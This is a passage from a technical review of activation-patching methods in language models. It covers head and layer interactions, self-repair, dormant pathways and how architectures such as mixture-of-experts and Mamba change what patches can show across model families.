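They measured $T$ in GPT-2 small on the same name-completion task. The earlier sites were heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, and the later ones were heads that copy the remaining name into the answer. Across 31 usable combinations of heads and prompts, the contrast was typically 0.00709 logits, or 2.62% of the later head's normal effect. The two heads' outputs were therefore very nearly additive, though in a typical run the largest deviation among the 256 tested states was 17.4%.

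In a preregistered replication on 24 new prompts, the contrast met both criteria for being small in all eight sentence templates. The comparison with unrelated control heads was inconclusive because many of those heads' contrasts were too close to rounding error, so Kadu and colleagues still treat the result as exploratory.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found much larger interactions in the same model on the same task. They replaced the outputs of groups of heads with outputs from a prompt with different names. Replacing the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and replacing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. If these effects added up, replacing all 144 would have lowered it by 6.19, but the drop was only 3.68. Replacing the other heads therefore lowered the logit difference when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.07 when the circuit had also been replaced.

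The two results are compatible. Kadu and colleagues fixed the later head's output to exclude any effect of the earlier head on it, so they tested only how the two outputs combine. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced whole groups of heads and let all the other heads recompute, so the interactions they measured include such effects.

The size of an interaction also depends on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that it can't exceed

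$$\|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|,$$

where $\delta_M$ is how far the patched component's output moves between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is how far the rest moves, and the last factor measures how strongly the later layers curve. Similar prompts keep the first two factors small. When the prompts for GPT-2 small differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, restoration and its reverse ranked the heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. When all the names differed, the correlation fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Name swaps and number rewordings could therefore involve different interactions in the same model, which is a reason not to label a whole model "distributed" or "localised".

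### Patching two layers together

*Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder et al., 2026) directly tests whether two layers have more effect together than separately. The researchers tested OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on eight tasks, such as saying whether a given animal can fly. In one run, the model read the instruction and then the animal's name. In the other, a meaningless filler token replaced the instruction. The researchers copied the state at the instruction's last token into the filler token, at one or two layers, and measured how far the correct answer rose in the model's ranking.

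Pairs of layers tended to work best. On the flying task in the 1-billion-parameter models, layers 3 and 7 together raised the answer much more than either layer did alone, and so did layers 3 and 4. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call these instruction vectors superadditive, because their joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects.

The way attention works may explain this. The filler token comes before the question, so it can't attend to an instruction. After a patch at layer 3, the next layers update the token's state without the context that the real instruction had. A patch at layer 7 corrects that state, but only after the question's tokens have attended to the uncorrected state in earlier layers. With both patches, the question's tokens can attend to a suitable version of the instruction at more layers. The patches therefore complement each other, as in the example where the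 model needs both paths.

The statistical tests are a weaker part of the study. For each of the ten best layer combinations, the researchers recorded in how many of 100 examples the joint effect was at least as large as the sum of the separate effects, and then ran a t-test. The published t-values are mostly between −1,000 and −5,000, which makes sense only if the test compared a share between 0 and 1 with 50 instead of 0.5. For example, a share of 0.01 gives

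$$t = \frac{0.01 - 50}{0.01} = -4999,$$

which is one of the published values. Working backwards from the results for layers 3 and 7 on the flying task, the joint effect matched or exceeded the sum in only 39 of 100 examples after supervised fine-tuning, and in about half after further training on human preferences. The average effect can still be superadditive if a minority of examples gain a lot, but the tests don't show that most examples behave this way.

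### Joint patches for the GSM8K failures

To test whether the failures in Mistral and Qwen are spread over many layers, an experimenter should start with rewordings that keep the same number of tokens and failures that recur when the model reruns the problem. Patching the embeddings at every changed position must then correct every failure, unless the code has a bug.

The next step is to patch the full state at the same positions after layers 1, 2, 3 and so on. High recovery in the early layers would mean that the original rates of 5% and 0% came from the patching procedure. If recovery falls in later layers, the experimenter can also patch later positions and give the model clean keys and values for the lower layers. If this restores the answers, the error has spread over positions or remains in the prompt's stored keys and values, and making each change separately would show which.

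Testing whether the failing computation is spread over many layers requires a different method, because a full-state patch restores the work of all earlier layers together. For Qwen, the experimenter could divide the attention and MLP blocks into two groups, layers 1 to 14 and layers 15 to 28. Four runs would be enough for each failure: neither group restored, only the first restored, only the second restored, and both restored. Any group that isn't restored has its outputs held at their corrupted values, because the later group would otherwise recompute from cleaner inputs and repair part of the damage.

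An interaction near zero between the groups would mean that their contributions are additive. A clearly negative interaction would mean that either group is enough, and a clearly positive one would mean that both are necessary. Only the positive result would fit an error that travels by redundant routes. If the contributions are additive, the experimenter can divide each group further to see whether a few blocks or many small ones are responsible.

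A worked solution has no single pair of logits to compare, so in these runs the experimenter should score the first token where the correct and failing solutions differ, and treat the identical text before it as part of the prompt. The experimenter should also repeat each joint patch with random states of the same size, because a patch that changes half the network is more likely to flip an answer by accident than a patch to one layer.

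## Do models compensate for the intervention?

The four-run test holds the unrestored blocks at their corrupted outputs because later layers would otherwise adjust to the change, which is called self-repair. When an experimenter removes one component, others change their outputs and partly compensate, so the measured effect is smaller than the component's own contribution. If some models do this more than others, the same intervention could have a large measured effect in one model and a small one in another.

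### Direct and total effect

A component's direct effect is what its output adds to the score while every other component's output stays fixed. Its total effect is how much the score changes when the experimenter removes the component and lets all later layers recompute. The repaired share is the part of the direct effect that the later layers make up:

$$\text{repaired share} = 1 - \frac{\text{total effect}}{\text{direct effect}}$$

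Here is an invented example, in logits:

| Contribution to the score | Intact model | Head removed |
|---|---|---|
| The head | 2.0 | 0 |
| A later backup head | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| A later MLP block that opposes the answer | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Score | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The head's direct effect is 2.0, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.6. After the removal, the backup head adds 0.8 more than before and the MLP block subtracts 0.6 less. Together, these changes make up for 1.4 of the 2.0, or 70%.

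### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found repair of about this size in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts and measured the logit of the model's original top answer.

"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" found that after an attention layer's output was replaced, a later attention layer often contributed more, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lowered the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Direct effect and compensation were most closely related at layer 23 of 32, where compensation explained 92% of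 the variance in the later layers' direct effects. They were barely related in early layers.

Earlier researchers suspected that dropout caused self-repair. Dropout is a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, so it might train other parts to serve as backups. But Chinchilla 7B shows self-repair and was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They used several sizes of Pythia and GPT-2 and the original Llama-7B, with up to a million tokens per model. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

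Many heads in later layers were partly repaired in all of these models, but the amount of repair varied greatly between heads and between tokens. Sometimes the layers after a removed head compensated for almost none of its lost effect, and sometimes they overcorrected, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda therefore reject any simple rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired".

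### Two mechanisms

Some of the repair needs no backup component at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a scaling factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and the division amplifies everything that remains. For a head with nothing but this normalisation step after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

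$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. A 2% change in scale has hidden almost 40% of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They had to limit each token's figure to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average, and they treat the result as a rough indication.

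The other mechanism is called anti-erasure. Some neurons in late MLP blocks partly cancel what an earlier head wrote. Removing the head leaves them less to cancel, which offsets part of the head's lost effect. A few neurons can account for much of this recovery. In Llama-7B, the neuron in the last layer that contributed most restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons involved change with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens.

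Backup heads also compensate in some circuits. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs reduced the logit difference by another 0.57, so the backups were compensating for the removed heads. With the normalisation factor held constant, about 80% of the backups' growth in importance remained.

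### Does self-repair differ between models?

Model size makes a large difference to compensation. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. They switched off name-copying heads until the direct loss was about 0.8 logits in each model, then measured how far the score actually fell.

| Model | Direct loss | Actual fall in score | Repaired share |
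|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 32% |

After damage to their name-copying heads, the three smallest models were slightly more confident in the right name than before. One reason is that smaller models tend to suppress the right name more when intact. Heads that suppress the predicted name lower the logit difference by about 25% in the intact Pythia-410M, compared with 5% in Pythia-12B, so damaging the name-copying heads removes more suppression in the smaller model.

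OPT, an older model family from Meta, shows a similar trend. When Gupta and colleagues rounded the heads' weights to 4 bits instead of removing the heads, the repaired share fell from 59% in OPT-125M to 2% in OPT-6.7B. Size can't explain the GSM8K results, though, because Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B are about the same size.

Two models with the same design could also differ in how much they compensate because of their training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on the name-completion task steadily increased the self-repair of one attention head.

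In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) had four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B v0.3) judge whether factual statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact. In every model, one or two MLP neurons, which Ahmad et al. call the core, carried more than half of the difference between the two verdicts.

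They moved the core gradually from its value on one statement to its value on the partner and measured how much each of 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the verdict. If $\lambda$ is 1 at the original value and −1 at the partner's value, the contribution of direction $r$ is approximately

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

$\text{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the direction responds to the core. For 52 of the 81 directions, $\gamma_r$ was reliably negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these directions counterweights because they oppose the core in the intact model and oppose it less as its signal weakens. On this account, much of what looks like an emergency response is a weakening of opposition that was already there. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the settings in between fairly well, with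 $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. That is more consistent with a gradual response than with a backup that suddenly switches on, though other smooth curves might fit too.

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest. However, Rushing and Nanda inserted outputs from unrelated text, which tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, while Ahmad and colleagues swapped values between nearly identical prompts, as activation patching does.

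Ahmad and colleagues plot one counterweight per model. Dividing its opposition in the intact model by the size of the model's whole verdict effect gives an order that looks promising:

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition from the plotted counterweight | 1% | 13% | 22% | 30% |
| Verdict effect lost when the core is swapped | 52.7% | 56.6% | 53.9% | 54.9% |
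| Recovery rate on reworded GSM8K problems | 72% | 5% | not tested | 0% |

The model with the weakest counterweight had the highest recovery rate, and the one with the strongest had the lowest. But this comparison uses one example neuron per model and a different task, and the middle row shows the opposite trend. Swapping the core is a small activation patch, and later layers could respond to it. The swap worked about equally well in all four models. Averaged over both directions, the figures correspond to a normalised recovery of 0.26 in Llama, 0.27 in Gemma and Qwen, and 0.28 in Mistral. So whatever blocked recovery in Qwen and Mistral on GSM8K doesn't block patches in those models generally.

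None of these studies measured self-repair and recovery on the same failures, so there is no direct evidence that differences in one cause differences in the other.

### Why restoration is less vulnerable

Self-repair mainly hides the effect of removing a component. This fits what Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for a name-copying head in GPT-2 small, which showed a negative interaction where corrupting the head changed the score less than restoring it did. Self-repair would weaken a restoration only if later components suppressed the signal that the patch brings back.

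Some components do suppress signals in this way. Rushing and Nanda added a head's output to the residual stream that the same head reads. One head in GPT-2 medium then contributed less, in proportion to the amount added, though other heads contributed more. The counterweights should behave similarly, since a response that fades as the core's signal weakens should return when a patch restores that signal.

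Even so, suppression doesn't automatically lower normalised recovery, because the clean score already includes its effect. In the first table's example, if a corrupted prompt switches off the head and changes nothing else, restoring the head raises the score by only 0.6. The gap between the clean and corrupted scores is also 0.6, so recovery is complete.

Recovery falls only if later components oppose the restored signal more than they oppose the rest of the clean signal. Suppose two heads each contribute 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and a later neuron subtracts a third of their total. The clean score is 4, and restoring either head gives 3 − 1 = 2, a recovery of 2/4 = 0.5. If the neuron instead subtracts two thirds of the first head's output and none of the second's, the clean score is still 4, but restoring the first head gives 3 − 2 = 1, a recovery of 0.25, and restoring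 the second gives 3, a recovery of 0.75.

Compensation could make some component patches look weak. It is less likely to affect a full-state patch. If the patch covers every position, later layers receive exactly the clean states and have nothing to compensate for. If some positions stay corrupted, later layers might suppress the restored signal because it conflicts with the information from those positions, but none of these studies tested that.

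Self-repair also predicts the wrong pattern for Qwen's GSM8K failures. It should make ablations look weaker than restorations, but in Han and colleagues' experiment, ablation often rescued Qwen's answers and restoration never did.

### High recovery through an unused route

A patch can also change a model's answer through a dormant pathway, a route that the model doesn't normally use for the task. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can happen when experimenters patch only a subspace, meaning one or a few directions within a state. Some experimenters use such patches to find where a model stores a particular piece of information.

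Their toy network copies its input $x$ into hidden units 1 and 3, leaves unit 2 at zero, and computes the output as

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3.$$

Only unit 3 transmits the input's value to the output. Unit 1 also varies with the input but can't affect the output. Unit 2 is always 0, although changing it could affect the output. The hidden state is (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5.

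Suppose we patch from the second run into the first along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. The two states differ by 4 in unit 1, and the patch splits this difference equally between units 1 and 2, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch succeeds completely even though it doesn't change unit 3, which carries the signal.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used an optimisation method to search an MLP block for a direction that encodes which of two names comes first. In the published results, which Tanyel and Ayvaz quote, patching this direction lowered the logit difference between the names by 46.7%, as intended, but patching the whole block raised it by 8%.

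Makelov and colleagues detect such cases by removing the part of the direction that can't affect the block's output and patching only what remains. If the effect mostly disappears, the patch probably relied on a dormant pathway.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects genuine signals. In the toy network, even unit 3 fails the test, because patching from 5 into 1 after the removal gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also note that the patches on GPT-2's MLP directions produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In their view, the effect is a fact about how networks represent information, not an illusion.

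The toy example shows that the test can give false alarms, but it doesn't make the direction in GPT-2 good evidence that the MLP block normally carries the name order. Makelov and colleagues themselves mention another possible reading, in which the block contains two signals that cancel each other out and the patch changes only one of them. On either reading, the patch produces an effect that the block as a whole doesn't have in a normal run.

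This problem can't explain Llama's 72%, because Han and colleagues replaced full states instead of searching for a direction. It matters when an experimenter chooses a direction because patching it works. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that the change along a direction is never larger than the natural difference between the two runs, so checking for unusually large states won't necessarily catch the problem. Patching the whole component as well would have exposed the mismatch in GPT-2.

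## Which design differences between models change what a patch can do?

Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B come from three developers. Their recovery rates could differ because of their architecture (the layout of the network) or because of other differences between the model families, such as the tokenizer, the training data and the training after pretraining. Comparing finished models from different families doesn't separate these effects.

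Some effects of architecture follow directly from a model's equations, so researchers can work them out without comparing models. They can isolate other effects by training two designs on the same data. Comparing a base model with a version fine-tuned from it instead isolates the effect of the later training, because the architecture, tokenizer and pretraining stay the same.

### Layers that reuse keys and values

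Gemma-4-E4B, whose last 18 layers reuse keys and values from earlier ones, is the clearest case of an effect that follows from the design. If we number its 42 layers from 0, the output for any layer $l$ from 23 onwards depends on

$$\text{logits} = F_l\big(h_T^{(l)}, K, V\big),$$

where $h_T^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at the final position and $K$ and $V$ are the reused keys and values for the whole prompt.

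Restoring the residual stream at every position after one of these layers therefore does not block all information from the corrupted prompt, because some still reaches the output through $K$ and $V$. The experimenter has to restore $h_T$, $K$ and $V$ together, and can then ignore the residual stream at all other positions.

Model design also affects how to read a layer-by-layer patching sweep. If patches at a subject's name stop working halfway up a standard transformer, attention has probably copied the relevant information to other positions. In Gemma-4-E4B, however, a patch made at a non-final position after any of the last 19 layers cannot affect the next token. In other transformers, this is guaranteed only after the final layer. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* marks these states in its layer scans so that readers don't mistake the zeros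 for a finding.

Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B all compute new keys and values in every layer, so this design can't explain their recovery rates.

### Recurrent and looped models

Mamba models have no attention. Each layer instead carries a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary of the text so far, from one token to the next. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, write the update at token $t$ as

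$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the input, $s_t$ the recurrent state and $y_t$ the output.

In a model with recurrent layers, restoring the residual stream at every position after one layer still guarantees the clean next token, because the layers above compute their recurrent states from the restored stream. Restoring it only at the last token does not guarantee this, because those layers carry states from the corrupted prompt.

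In a recurrent model, a patch can also replace what the model carries forward from earlier tokens. Suppose the two prompts differ only before token 50. If the experimenter restores every layer's recurrent state at token 50, nothing from the corrupted text should reach the later tokens. Mamba layers also contain a short convolution that reads the last few inputs (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*), so the patch must restore those inputs too. In a transformer, the same patch must restore the keys and values of all 50 tokens in every layer. A hybrid such as Nemotron 3.5, which combines Mamba-2 layers with attention, needs both kinds of patch.

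The recurrent state can contain information that is hard to find in the residual stream. Wang and Reid asked Mamba-2 about the northern border of the state where the Space Needle stands. They used a lens that converts internal states into word rankings to track "Seattle", which the prompt never mentions. In the recurrent state of block 28, "Seattle" ranked first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it fell out of the top 100 at every block during the phrase "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token.

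Editing both the recurrent state and the residual stream can work less well than editing only one. When Wang and Reid edited Mamba-3's recurrent state to replace one intermediate concept with another, the model gave the answer that matched the new concept in 16 of 90 trials. When they edited the residual stream as well, it did so in none. These edits pushed the states along chosen directions rather than copying them from a clean run, so a true patch might behave differently.

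*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) patched groups of activation dimensions in Mamba. The strongest groups scored 0.72 for necessity but only 0.58 for sufficiency, which the study interprets as a sign of distributed computation. But the same gap appears in transformers. In GPT-2 small, corrupting the heads that detect a repeated name affects the model's behaviour, but restoring any one of them has little effect.

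Paulo and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of recurrence by comparing Mamba 2.8B with BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size pretrained on the same dataset. They fine-tuned both models on the same chat data, then steered them by adding the average difference in activations between examples with and without a behaviour. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. With the data held constant, the recurrent design made only a modest difference to steering, though the experiment didn't test restoration.

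Looped transformers run the same layers several times, so "after layer 5" refers to a different state in each pass. According to *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), the experimenter must also specify which pass to patch, and can either apply the patch once or keep it in place during later passes. These interventions differ because the next pass can overwrite a state that was restored only once.

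### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The router's scores are a linear function of the hidden state, as *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) notes, so a patch can change which experts run. Suppose the router selects only the highest-scoring expert, and expert 5 scores 2.0 while expert 9 scores 1.9. A partial patch that raises expert 9's score by 0.2 makes the router select expert 9 instead, and the block's output may change abruptly. Restoring every position avoids this problem because the router then receives clean states too.

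In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) held the routing fixed to measure single experts. They added noise to the subject of a factual prompt, then restored either a whole expert block at the last token or only one expert's contribution. They chose the layer and expert using 128 facts per model and tested them on 128 others. The scores below are gains in the logit difference between the true answer and a false one.

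| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer | 128 | 8 |
| Experts active per token | 8 | 2 |
| Gain from restoring the whole block | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Gain from restoring the chosen expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Chosen expert's advantage over other active experts | 0.400 | −0.175 |

In Qwen3, a single expert accounted for about half of the block's effect. In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other active one, but restoring both experts the router had picked gained 0.303 more than restoring random pairs. A successful block patch can therefore depend on one expert or on several.

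The Qwen3 result also shows that a recovery rate based on the model's top prediction can miss a patch's effect. Restoring the chosen expert raised the true answer's probability in 67.2% of cases but never made it the top prediction, so that rate would have been zero.

Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's finer division into 128 experts may allow more specialised roles, but they stress that a comparison of two models can't establish this. Qwen3 and Mixtral also differ in tokenizer and training, and they were tested on different sets of facts.

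### Training designs side by side

Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, trained one-layer transformers on the same small tasks and changed only the design of the MLP block. One task was to add 7 to a three-digit number, one digit at a time. After training, they removed the block's output to see how much of the task attention could do alone. The table gives the share of correct output digits, averaged over five training runs.

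| MLP design | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11.9% |
| Gated | 9.7% |
| Standard, a quarter of the width | 23.7% |
| Four experts, one per token | 44.3% |
| Four experts, one per token, chosen by an untrained router | 49.1% |
| Four experts, two per token | 18.7% |

Attention contributed much more in the model with four experts than in the standard model, although the two had about the same total number of MLP parameters. An untrained router had the same effect, so learned specialisation wasn't necessary. Smithline and Mascioli attribute about 12 points of the difference to the smaller MLP available to each token and about 21 to the division into experts. But these effects don't simply add up, because the model with two experts per token scored below the narrow model, even though only the former divides its MLP into experts.

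If attention contributes more to a model's answer, restoring attention outputs should recover more of the behaviour and restoring MLP outputs should recover less. The table is only indirect evidence for this because it comes from ablation. But attention also contributed about 60% of the correct answer's logit in the intact expert model, compared with about 40% in the standard one.

The effect depends on the task. When the models counted how often each symbol occurred in a list, expert and standard models differed by only 0.5 points after the removal. Smithline and Mascioli don't claim that the sizes of these effects carry over to large language models.

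Gated MLP blocks multiply two sets of neuron activations together. In models trained on modular addition, gating changed how information was spread within the block but didn't shift computation to attention. The share of a neuron's activity that followed a single frequency averaged 0.34 in standard blocks and 0.17 in gated ones, although both solved the task. Single-neuron patches might therefore look weaker in gated models even when patches of the whole block work equally well. This matters when comparing GPT-2, which has no gating, with Llama, Mistral and Qwen, which all use gated blocks, but it can't explain differences among those three.

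### Normalisation and attention windows

Almost all recent transformers normalise the input to each block, as Paulo and colleagues note. Gemma 2 also normalises each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, and OLMo 2 normalises the output instead of the input. Normalising the output can make the measured effect of one attention head depend on the other heads.

Suppose an attention block has two heads. In the clean run, head A outputs (3, 0) and head B outputs (0, 4), so their sum has length 5. If the block rescales its output to length 1, it adds (0.6, 0.8) to the residual stream. In the corrupted run, head A outputs (0, 0) and head B's output is unchanged, so the block adds (0, 1). Restoring head A adds 0.6 in the first direction but reduces head B's contribution from 1 to 0.8. Without output normalisation, head B's contribution would stay at 4.

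Restoring the whole block avoids this side effect because it restores both heads. The guarantee for full-state patches also holds, since each layer still reads only the residual stream below it. In Laubrock's authorship experiment, swapping all states after layer 16 undid the effect of fine-tuning in OLMo 2, so normalised outputs don't prevent this kind of patch from working.

Sliding-window attention limits how far back each layer can attend. With a window of $w$ tokens, a layer can move information forwards by at most $w-1$ positions. If $k$ layers remain above a patch and all of them use this window, the patch can affect the next token only if it lies within $k(w-1)$ positions of the end. With a window of 1,024 tokens and two layers left, a patch more than 2,046 positions back cannot affect it.

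Sliding-window attention can't explain Mistral's low recovery rate. The first Mistral-7B used a window of 4,096 tokens, far longer than a GSM8K problem, and version 0.2, which Han and colleagues tested, has no sliding window.

### Where models recall facts

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated Meng and colleagues' fact-tracing experiment on 17 GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models. This is the largest cross-family comparison of restoration covered here. For each model, they chose 100 facts it already predicted correctly, added noise to the subject's embeddings, and restored one attention or MLP output at a time.

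Restoring early MLP outputs at the last token of the subject's name had the largest effect in most GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them, restoring early attention outputs at that token also had a large effect. Attention appears to be the more important of the two for these models in the main comparison, but both appear to contribute in the results for the other sizes.

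A second test, called severing, gave different results. Choe and colleagues started with a restored state but held one attention or MLP output at its corrupted value in the layers where the effect of restoration was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restoration effect disappeared.

| | Severing the MLP | Severing attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 69.52% | 31.32% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.40% | 10.82% |
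| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 83.55% | 8.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.60% | −0.14% |

By this measure, Qwen and LLaMA are nearly the same, and GPT-2 XL differs from both. Attention also appears to matter less in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL, which is the reverse of the restoration result.

Choe and colleagues think severing underestimates attention's effect because information can reach the output by other routes. They therefore ran a knockout test, which set the attention or MLP outputs to zero at the last subject token across five neighbouring layers, and counted how many of the model's 50 most probable tokens were related to the subject. Removing early attention greatly reduced this count in Qwen, which agrees with the restoration result. But knockout and severing could disagree even if both worked perfectly, because knockout removes more layers and measures general associations with the subject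 rather than the probability of one fact.

All three results would make sense if Qwen's early attention supplies information that its MLP blocks then use to recall the fact. Restoring the attention output would give later MLP blocks a cleaner input, so they could recompute the answer. Severing the MLP blocks would prevent this, while severing attention would have little effect because the restored state already contains what attention supplied. If so, the restoration result doesn't establish Choe and colleagues' interpretation that Qwen stores facts in attention.

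The split between families also has exceptions. Early attention contributed clearly in GPT-2 Large, although the smaller and larger GPT-2 models have the same basic design. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, restoration showed no clear role for attention, but knocking out early attention caused a clear drop.

The DeepSeek models are existing Qwen and LLaMA models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its own model, DeepSeek-R1. In the restoration test, each kept the pattern of the model it started from. This helps to rule out the further training as the cause of the difference between model families, which could still come from the original architecture, tokenizer or pretraining data.

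### Tokenization and design as explanations

When a name has several tokens, attention has to combine them at the last one, which could make early attention look important. To test whether this explained Qwen's results, Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration experiment with 100 facts whose subjects were single tokens. Qwen's early attention still stood out, so multi-token names don't explain the pattern.

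The attention output may not contain the fact itself. Each position can also attend to itself, so even when the subject's name is a single token, a clean attention output may only restore the subject's identity, which the noise had hidden.

They also compared the models' design features, but none matched the pattern:

| | MLP hidden size | Attention heads in total | Vocabulary | Strongest early effect |
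|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 1,200 | 50,257 | MLP |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 8,192 | 512 | 128,256 | MLP |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 14,336 | 1,024 | 128,256 | MLP |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8,960 | 336 | 151,936 | Attention |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 13,824 | 1,920 | 152,064 | Attention |

The Qwen models have both the fewest and the most attention heads, and their MLP sizes fall between those of the two LLaMA models, so neither feature separates Qwen from LLaMA. Grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, doesn't separate them either, because both use it. Qwen has a larger vocabulary than the other models, but Choe and colleagues doubt that this is the cause, because LLaMA's vocabulary is nearly as large and LLaMA's pattern resembles GPT-2's.

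The table covers only three model families, so any feature unique to the Qwen models would fit the pattern, whether or not it is the cause. The comparison also omits that Qwen2.5 adds learned constants, called biases, when it computes queries, keys and values, while LLaMA doesn't. But GPT-2 has these biases too, and its strongest early effect is in the MLP, so biases alone can't explain the pattern either.

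### Comparing two numbers

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, looked for the attention heads that six models use to answer questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" All six answered at least 98% correctly. The corrupted prompt swapped the two numbers, and the researchers restored one head at a time at the last token. These are the normalised recoveries for the two strongest heads in each model:

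| | Strongest head | Second-strongest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.371 | 0.204 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.317 | 0.277 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.332 | 0.168 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.217 | 0.126 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.232 | 0.090 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.083 | 0.070 | 1.2 |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models rely on a few localised heads while Llama and Gemma spread the computation more widely. The head scores support this for Gemma but not for Llama. Llama's strongest head stands out from its second strongest more clearly than the top head in any Qwen model does, and it recovers slightly more than the strongest head in Qwen2.5-7B.

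They also reduced the residual stream to its two main directions of variation to see where the answer first becomes visible. In Qwen, the "yes" and "no" prompts separated only after the layer with the strongest heads. The prompts separated two layers before that layer in Llama and about seven before it in Gemma. This suggests that the strongest heads in Llama and Gemma pass on an existing signal. However, the signal in Qwen may also exist earlier, in a direction with too little variation to appear in the plots.

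Qwen3 changed the attention design by removing the biases and adding a normalisation step for queries and keys, but models across the Qwen family still solved this task in similar ways. These details therefore don't appear to determine the circuit. Shared data and training methods could explain the similarity, as could the design features that Qwen kept.

### Steering across 36 models

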